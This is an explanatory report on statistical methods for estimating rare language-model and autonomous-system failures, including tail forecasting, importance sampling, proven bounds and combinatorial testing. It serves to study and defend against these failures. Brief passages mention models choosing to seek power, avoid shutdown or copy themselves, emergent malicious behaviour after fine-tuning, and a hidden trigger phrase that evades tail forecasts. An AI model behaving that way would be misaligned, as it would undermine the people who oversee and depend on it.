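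The best-known version of the argument is about cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

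Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. They did this while carrying passengers, not in tests before release, and RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Testing for less severe outcomes takes fewer miles. Human drivers cause about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human benchmarks, but its cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so the reduction may not hold elsewhere.

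### What prior knowledge can add

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, replied that engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. In their method, an assessor states how confident she is that the car already meets its design goal, which in their example is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. The method then assumes the worst case consistent with her belief, in which the car either only just meets the goal or has a death rate just above the human rate.

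If she starts out 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, her odds are 9 to 1. To be 95% confident, she needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to improve them by a factor of 2.1. This takes 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. If she starts out 10% confident, the test has to improve the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million clean miles.

The saving is only as justified as the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They also show that no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the design goal.

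Littlewood and Strigini had been more pessimistic about such evidence. They argued that a development method that succeeded in all ten previous projects has about a 92% chance of succeeding in the next, and only if the new project resembles the old ones. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours without failure that a system will probably last a million must have put the chance of this at 46% beforehand.

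Strong prior confidence in a language model is especially hard to justify. The obvious source is the record of an earlier version, but a modest change in training can have wide effects. For example, training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Limits outside the model, such as software that denies it network access, are closer to the car's backup system because engineers can verify them separately.

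Littlewood and Strigini also suggested designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on software being extremely reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a separate filter. If the model fails once in 10,000 prompts and the filter misses one failure in 100, harmful answers should reach users only once in a million prompts.

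This calculation assumes that the filter is no more likely to miss the model's failures than other harmful answers. In experiments, independently written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second program adds less protection than multiplying the failure rates suggests. An evaluator could check the filter on 300 of the model's own failures, the number needed for a bound of 1 in 100 on its miss rate. But at one failure in 10,000 prompts, collecting them would take about 3 million random prompts, as many as testing the combined system directly.

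## How failures too rare to observe are estimated

With only pass-or-fail marks, n clean trials cannot bound the failure rate much below 3/n. A tighter bound requires more information from each trial. For example, two prompts may both pass although one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the harmful output and the other 1 in a trillion. Several groups of researchers use such differences to estimate the rates of failures that nobody has seen yet. Their methods work only if the rare failures are measurably connected to more common behaviour. The main reason to doubt these methods for the most worrying failures is that those failures may not be connected in this way.

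### Forecasting from the most dangerous test prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst prompt will be after release, when a model receives far more prompts than it did in the test. Their method starts with a random sample of prompts from the deployment distribution, perhaps 1,000 of them, and an elicitation probability p for each. The evaluator converts each probability into a score,

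score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Probabilities such as one in a million and one in ten thousand lie close together near zero, and taking logarithms twice spreads them out. She then takes the ten highest scores, plots each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fits a straight line. Extending the line gives the scores of prompts too rare for the test to contain.

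The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the expected highest score by the same amount.

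Adding a fixed amount to the score is the same as multiplying −ln p by a fixed factor. Suppose 1 in 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability p of at least 10^-6, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by 2/3.

| Most dangerous prompt in | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
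| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 (forecast) |

An evaluator who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will typically include one that produces a failure about 1.7% of the time.

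Adding up the risk along the whole line gives an overall failure rate of about 1.3 in a million in this example. Roughly 60% of the failures come from the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts would usually include none of those. But small errors can change the forecast a lot. If the most dangerous prompt in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 3 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 0.017 to 0.003.

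### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the pretrained models these were built from.

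The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most prompts in a sample are unremarkable, so they largely determine the curve's shape, and the curve can fit the extremes badly. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

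The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate in larger tests. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from about 900 prompts to about 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

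Elicitation probabilities are hard to measure by sampling, because a prompt that fails once in a million tries takes millions of answers to measure. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens in a single pass. This leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a key word. The forecasts of when the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time.

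The researchers also applied the method to behaviour no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast probability of the worst choice was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Developers would need a forecast most when the probability of the worst choice had not exceeded one half under any system prompt in the test. On those questions the method's advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the baseline.

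All of these experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model once it is public. A developer could match later prompts more closely by sampling past traffic, but the sample would not include uses people have yet to invent.

### Estimating one prompt's failure probability

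Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a test can miss when it takes one answer per prompt. They gave five openly available models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they took the model's most probable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

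| Model | Single most probable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B looked as safe as Qwen2.5-7B when each request was answered once, but it failed on more requests when each was answered 10,000 times. Part of the increase may be due to the grader's false alarms. A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of requests at least once. The grader's true false-alarm rate is probably well below that, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo.

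Angell and colleagues wanted to measure such probabilities without sampling 10,000 answers each time. They used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. It draws samples from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

For example, a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. A coin biased to land heads 90% of the time does so in 12% of attempts. A run of 20 heads is about 127,500 times as likely with the biased coin, so we can estimate the fair coin's rate by flipping the biased coin and counting each run as 1/127,500 of a success. The average is then 0.12/127,500, or about one in a million, which is the fair coin's actual rate. A hundred attempts with the biased coin give this estimate to within about 27%, while the fair coin would need around 14 million attempts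 for the same precision.

For a language model, the biased coin is a modified copy that gives harmful answers more often. The evaluator samples k answers x₁, …, x_k from the copy and calculates

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the copy gives it. On average, over many repetitions, this equals the original model's elicitation probability, provided that the two models share support. That is, the copy must have some chance of producing every answer that the original could produce. If it can never produce a certain kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out.

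The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

Shared support does not guarantee a good estimate. Suppose that 20 tails in a row also counted as a failure. The fair coin's failure probability would double, but the biased coin would produce 20 tails only once in 10^20 attempts. In practice, the estimate would be half the true value every time, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. A model can fail in many ways, and a copy that produces only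 the easiest failures will yield stable estimates that are too low. On rare occasions, an answer with an enormous weight will make the estimate jump.

Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues built their modified copies from examples of the failure, and an evaluator may not have any examples if the failure is rare enough. Yang and colleagues' method of making the copy doesn't need them. They tested it on more than 300 events for which they could obtain reliable reference values, including the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest token events, those with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. With 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true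 probability. This is good evidence that the mathematics works for such low probabilities, but a particular token is much easier to define and look for than an agent's decision to delete a database, for example.

Even an exact figure for one prompt applies only to that wording. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safeguards, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about belittling people, the estimate for Phi-4 went from 5 in a trillion in the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 in the worst rewording. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling. An evaluator therefore needs estimates for many prompts, and has to use something like the straight-line forecast to extend them to prompts she hasn't tried.

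Angell and colleagues made such a forecast, using 30% of the reworded requests to estimate the risk in the other 70%, with good results. The task was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and would have contained rewordings of the same requests.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier posed the general problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it low probability estimation. The evaluator has a model, an exactly specified distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, and must estimate the probability that an output has the property when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. In their experiments the model always output its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

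The experiments used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random strings of English words. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token next. Running each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, gave reference probabilities, and the experiments used tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

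Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. This can fail completely if the search finds no such input. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave as if they were random.

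They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 inputs, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the chosen token. An evaluator can use this method without finding an input that causes the failure. Importance sampling did best in their tests and this method came next, while a simple bell-curve fit did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

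*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) re-examined this comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Outside an experiment, an evaluator does not have the true probabilities, so they cannot make this adjustment.

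Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced their own method, which searches the space of activations in stages. When both kinds of error counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did best because its errors are mostly overestimates. The best estimator therefore depends on how serious the evaluator considers each kind of error. For catastrophic failures, a cautious evaluator might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, as long as false alarms are tolerable.

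The reference values are also imprecise for the lowest probabilities. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives the reference a standard error of about 48%. No one knows whether the ranking holds for models of ordinary size. Methods that search among activations can also go wrong by finding activations that no actual text would produce.

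### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this with a system called RARETRAP, which needs only a model's answers and so works on commercial models. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, the probability of the last is

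P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_{m−1}).

Multiplying three probabilities of one tenth gives one in a thousand, and estimating each one takes far fewer samples than estimating the product directly.

Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would generate 20,000 tokens or more in response to a short prompt. They started with 1,000 random prompts, of which the worst tenth drew at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer also reached 878 tokens, until they had a new group of 1,000 prompts. They repeated this with the worst tenth of each new group, which raised the threshold to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000.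 It required 3,700 answers, and the same number of direct samples would have produced one or two failures.

Eshra and colleagues needed a distribution of prompts that they could write down exactly, so that they could make small changes to a prompt and track its probability. For each prompt, they drew 200 random numbers, used them to pick 40 points among the token embeddings of a small language model, and took the nearest token to each point. The prompts are therefore strings of tokens chosen without regard to meaning. All 200 prompts tried on the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning led to answers of more than 20,000 tokens. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

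These probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see the behaviour. They also depend on which small model supplies the embeddings. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into extreme repetition was 5% with one small model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models under the same artificial conditions, not for predicting rates after release.

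Their estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities. The method also assumes that each prompt has one fixed answer, but the commercial models sampled their answers at random, so an answer may have passed a threshold partly by luck.

More importantly, the chain needs a graded measure of severity. Answer length and repetition can be graded, since an answer of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but many harmful actions have no obvious halfway point. If an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, counting deletions doesn't help the evaluator choose which of the harmless prompts to change. The evaluator would need another measure that rises before the failure, and the estimate would be unreliable if some failures happened without it rising.

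### What a proven bound covers

None of these estimates is guaranteed to be close to the truth. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a more limited guarantee, a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. A program searches the tree for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. Any harmful answers it misses would only increase the total, so the bound is "sound", meaning that it never exceeds the true probability. A poor search gives a bound that is correct but too low to be useful.

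In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, direct sampling found no harmful answers to a prompt, and the usual confidence interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same amount of computation, the tree search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. This refutes any claim that the model will never answer this prompt harmfully, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the upper limit is still the ordinary confidence limit of 5.2%. To prove an upper bound close to zero, the search would have to cover answers that account for almost all of the probability and find them harmless, which isn't feasible for answers of normal length.

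The proof applies to one prompt, one model and one set of sampling settings. It also assumes the grader's verdicts are correct, and requires that an answer marked as harmful stays harmful however it continues. A list of forbidden words meets that requirement, and Nazeri and colleagues used such lists in several experiments. But an answer can contain a forbidden word and still be harmless, so the guarantee then covers only whether forbidden words appear.

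### When a smooth tail can be trusted

A forecast of failures nobody has observed is an extrapolation in the everyday sense. It extrapolates from small numbers of prompts to large ones, not from one region of input space to another, and it can be wrong even if every future prompt comes from the same distribution as the test. Anthropic compares it to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. That prediction can fail in summer, when many lakes have a thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few metres. Readings taken only above it would give a smooth and misleading trend.

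Some failures seem to have near misses that a trend could detect. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B and sampled first five answers to each, then 150. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. They then used only the prompts' text and the first-round results to predict which prompts with five safe answers would later produce an unsafe one. Of the tenth they ranked as most dangerous, 41% did, compared with 16% of all prompts with five safe answers. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well.

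The ranking therefore predicts hidden failures better than chance, but about three quarters of them were outside the top tenth. It was less useful for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, where 7% of the top tenth failed, compared with 4% overall. Some of these failures may also be grading errors, since the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of the answers both graded.

Extrapolation can't predict failures from a rare trigger that produces no near misses, because the sample contains no trend toward them. Suppose the straight-line example above describes a model's ordinary prompts, but one prompt in 100,000 also contains a particular phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores will be the same as if the phrase did not exist. The evaluator will then forecast about 1.3 failures per million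 prompts, when the true number is about 11. A better fit would not help, because the sample contains no prompts with the phrase. Extreme value theory describes the largest of very many draws, and 1,000 may be too few for it to apply if the model behaves differently on one prompt in 100,000.

The other methods would do little better. A search for inputs can follow a gradual rise in risk, but it has nothing to follow if the risk jumps from almost zero to one at a single phrase. RARETRAP has the same problem if the answers don't get gradually worse before the failure. Importance sampling over answers can measure the failure probability of a prompt that includes the phrase, but only if the evaluator already has such a prompt. Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure, so it could in principle do more, but only if the trigger leaves some trace in the activations on ordinary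 inputs. Treating outputs as random works for SHA-256, whose outputs have no exploitable pattern, but it would miss a trigger deliberately trained into a model, because the trigger is a pattern.

A smooth tail seems more trustworthy when the failures come from a single mechanism that varies in strength, such as a tendency to refuse that is weaker for some wordings than for others. An evaluator can partly check this by fitting the line to 1,000 prompts, testing whether it predicts the worst of 100,000, and comparing the kinds of prompts that are most dangerous in each set. If those in the larger set are in a new language or format, a different mechanism is probably causing those failures, even if the line's prediction was accurate.

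How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues went at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, and they suggest that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance they checked. They propose fitting other extreme-value distributions and adding estimates of uncertainty, which would help show when the data do not determine the tail. However, an error range calculated from the ten highest scores would not account for a trigger absent from the prompts that produced those scores.

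A high forecast is therefore more useful than a low one. If the line predicts a serious failure within the first day of use, developers have good reason to fix the problem before release, and they can start with the highest-scoring prompts. A low forecast covers only the kinds of failure that produced the scores it is based on. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast with real prompts after release. This could reveal a gradual departure from the line in time to act, but it would not detect a trigger that produces no near misses before it causes a failure.

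## Testing by covering categories and combinations

A combination can be very rare in real use and still be easy to write. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is in Thai, one in 1,000 asks for a film script, and the two are unrelated. Then one prompt in a million is a Thai request for a film script. An evaluator who samples real traffic would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including one, but she could write one herself in a minute.

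There are far too many such combinations to test them all. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, assumes that each failure depends on only a few features of the input. If that is true, a fairly small set of tests can include every combination of a few features, and so trigger every failure.

### Most software faults need few conditions

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argued that if combinations of at most n factors trigger all the faults in an ordinary program, testing every combination of n factors is effectively as good as testing everything, at least when each factor has only a few possible values.

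Records of real faults suggest that n, the number of values that must combine to trigger a fault, is small. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, summarises a study of three software systems in which testing all pairs of values could have found 70% of the reported faults, and testing all triples could have found 90%. Finding every fault required testing combinations of six values. Among 109 medical devices recalled in the United States, testing all pairs was enough to detect 97% of the flaws. For a web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) traced roughly 40% of failures to a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% to a pair. They had not yet seen a fault that needed seven factors.

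The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. One likely reason is that programs branch on explicit conditions, and programmers rarely write a condition that checks ten things at once.

Fault reports are biased because they include only faults that someone has run into, and a fault triggered only by ten conditions together would seldom turn up. NIST also points to several studies in which tests covering all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. That is better evidence, but exhaustive testing is possible only when there are few enough inputs to try them all. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cautioned that testers can never know in advance how many factors must combine to trigger a fault.

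### Twenty attributes in 28 tests

A covering array is a list of tests that includes, for any t factors, every combination of their values at least once. The simplest useful case is t = 2, or pairwise coverage. If a prompt has three attributes with two possible values each, there are eight full combinations, but four tests can cover all the pairs.

| Test | Language | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
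| 1 | English | Question | Short |
| 2 | English | Story | Long |
| 3 | Thai | Question | Long |
| 4 | Thai | Story | Short |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. The tests would miss a failure that occurs only in long Thai stories, because it depends on three values at once.

The saving is much larger with more attributes. Twenty attributes with four values each have 4^20 full combinations, about 1.1 trillion. But they form only 190 pairs of attributes, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 3,040 value pairs to cover. Every test covers 190 of these. Colbourn lists an array of 28 tests that covers all pairs for 24 four-valued attributes, and dropping four of its columns leaves 28 tests that cover all pairs for 20.

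The number of tests also grows slowly as attributes are added. In Colbourn's list, 40 tests are enough for 128 four-valued attributes, and 52 are enough for 576. Random tests show why. Twenty four-valued attributes have 3,040 value pairs, and a random test misses any given pair with probability 15/16, so n random tests miss 3,040 × (15/16)^n pairs on average. This average falls below 1 at n = 125. Since the number of missed pairs is always a whole number, at least one set of 125 tests must miss none. Doubling the number of attributes roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but each test covers on average a sixteenth of the pairs that remain, so about 21 more tests are enough to offset the increase. Clever constructions need fewer tests than random choice, and the number they need also grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes.

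Covering larger combinations costs much more. The table applies the same calculation to 20 attributes with four values each.

| Attributes combined | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on tests | Random tests that leave less than one uncovered on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 16 | 125 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 64 | about 710 |
| 4 | 1.2 million | 256 | about 3,600 |
| 6 | 159 million | 4,096 | about 77,000 |

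Even the tests in the last row are feasible for a developer who can run a model cheaply. The 28-test array can contain at most 28 of the 64 combinations of values for any three attributes, so it will miss most failures that occur only when three attributes have particular values.

A model's answers vary randomly, so a test can miss a failure even when it includes the value pair that causes it. In the 28-test array, a given pair appears fewer than two times on average. If the pair causes a failure in only 10% of answers, a single run of the array will probably miss it. Running the array 29 times, preferably with new wording each time, would take 812 answers and give at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

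A covering array also can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because it deliberately includes rare combinations far more often than users do. If every test passes, no pair on the list reliably causes a failure, but this doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate as the rule of three does.

### Whether language models fail this way

The finding that most software failures involve few factors may not hold for neural networks, which have no explicit conditions for a programmer to keep short. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial tests of deep learning assume it does, and that they aim for varied inputs without modelling how the factors interact.

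Some support comes from arithmetic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. A single value often accounted for most of a model's failures on a template. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, came from versions in which a certain fraction was 2/7. On another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions with one particular number set to 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of failures on one template came from versions with an area of 35. That model typically went wrong when multiplying 35 by 43, so a second number probably mattered too.

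These are the most striking cases, and failures on some other templates were spread more evenly. Kim and colleagues also counted a failure only when a majority vote over many answers was wrong, which removes random errors and makes the pattern sharper. The result is less encouraging for covering arrays than it first appears, because an evaluator who listed "fraction" as an attribute and chose four typical values would probably have left out 2/7. The trigger phrase that defeats forecasts of rare failures is an extreme case of the same problem, since it is a single factor but nobody could list all the phrases it might be.

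Wan and Wang (2026) tested covering arrays directly in *M3-Test*, using four small models that answer questions about images. Each test altered the image in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. They ran all 400 for 1,500 questions, so they could check afterwards what any smaller selection of tests would have found.

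When alterations were combined, two Qwen models failed at least once on more than a quarter of the questions they answered correctly under each alteration alone. The table shows the percentage of these vulnerable questions that 25 tests per question would have exposed.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array | 53 | 57 |
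| Strongest alterations first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80 | 80 |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than the rule of trying the strongest alterations first. Wan and Wang built 64 arrays, and even the best of them did worse than that rule for all four models. The arrays treated the kind and strength of each alteration as four factors and covered all pairs of them. But a failure could depend on all four factors at once, and covering all pairs isn't guaranteed to reveal it.

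Failures also depended on the question. Each Qwen model failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests, but the failures affected many questions, typically under several conditions each. Running the 400 conditions on a single question would have covered every listed combination and could still have found no failures. The strongest-first rule also missed some failures. Among questions that passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations, 14% (Qwen2.5-VL) and 11% (Qwen3-VL) failed under at least one weaker combination.

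The order learned from other models did best, but it requires full results from those models, which took hundreds of thousands of answers to collect. A developer who tests successive versions of a model may already have such results. For a new kind of test, a covering array is a reasonable start, but complete pairwise coverage does not mean that few failures remain.

### Coverage inside the network

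Another approach measures coverage inside the model instead of listing attributes of the input. Programmers have long tracked code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Code coverage doesn't help with a neural network, which runs almost the same code on every input. In 2017 researchers proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test input.

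Neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and each is active on a random half of inputs, independently of the others. After 20 inputs, the expected number of neurons that have never been active is 1,000/2^20, or about 0.001. The test has almost certainly reached full coverage, but it has tried only 20 of the 2^1000 possible patterns of activity. Unlike a line of code, which does the same thing each time it runs, a neuron also has an effect that depends on what the other neurons are doing.

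Later criteria divide each neuron's activity into finer ranges or count combinations of neurons. DeepCT, for example, records which combinations tests have produced and generates inputs for the missing ones. *M3-Test* cites a later evaluation in which raising neuron coverage did not reliably reveal more defects, so Wan and Wang judged their test suites by the failures they exposed. An input that produces unusual neuron activity may be unnatural but not dangerous.

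These criteria are harder to apply to larger models. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion neuron pairs, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) says that DeepCT may need a lot of computation for large models. A tester can also set a prompt's language and length directly, but has to search for text that activates a given pair of neurons. Even a high neuron-coverage score would not be good evidence that a language model is safe.

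### Choosing the most dangerous conditions

Covering arrays treat every combination as equally important, but a tester with a small budget may prefer to concentrate on conditions where a failure would do the most harm. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tried this on a program that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera. A language model proposed risky conditions, and Hüger reviewed the list and kept six "slices": night, pedestrians near vehicles that might hide them, small or distant pedestrians, blur, glare and crowds. Each slice's weight reflects how serious a missed pedestrian would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how likely people are to trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices.

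Hüger picked the 200 highest-scoring images from a pool of 1,000. Of these, 98.5% showed a critical failure, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images. A critical failure means that the detector missed at least one pedestrian in an image that belonged to at least one slice.

The second condition explains most of the difference. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so a typical random sample could not have scored much above 37% even if the detector had missed someone in every image. Random sampling scored 34.0%. Failures were also common, with the detector missing 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random images and 87.3% in the selected ones. The experiment shows that the scores are useful for directing inspection to the listed conditions, but it doesn't test whether they help find rare failures.

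Three of the slices also relied on the detector's own output. An image could count as showing a small pedestrian, a crowd or someone near a vehicle only if the detector found a person in it. An image in which it missed everybody could therefore be left out of the slices that mattered most.

A selection from a fixed pool also cannot contain conditions that the pool lacks. Only two of the 1,000 images were tagged as night scenes and three as glare. The selected set contained both night images but none of the glare images. The language model had also suggested a slice for pedestrian crossings, but Hüger left it out because the available signals could not identify crossings reliably. Hüger recommends publishing the results with a list of the slices that have too few examples, so that readers don't take a good average as evidence about driving at night.

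### Generating the missing situations

A simulator can create conditions that a pool of recordings lacks. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robot controllers by introducing eight kinds of fault into simulations. One fault swaps the roles of two objects in the instruction, another delays the commands to one arm, and a third makes the robot let go before the receiver is ready. Six tasks, two controllers and eight faults make 96 combinations, of which 74 were applicable.

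The tests included all 74 combinations in each of five repetitions, but only 63 produced valid evidence. Evaluators should report coverage based on the combinations that produced valid evidence, because a plan can include every combination and still leave gaps in the results. The method exposed robots to safety challenges at about the same rate as random choice among valid tests, so its advantage was breadth, not more challenges per test. In 82 runs the robot completed its task but violated a safety rule, and a test that checked only for task completion would have passed all of them.

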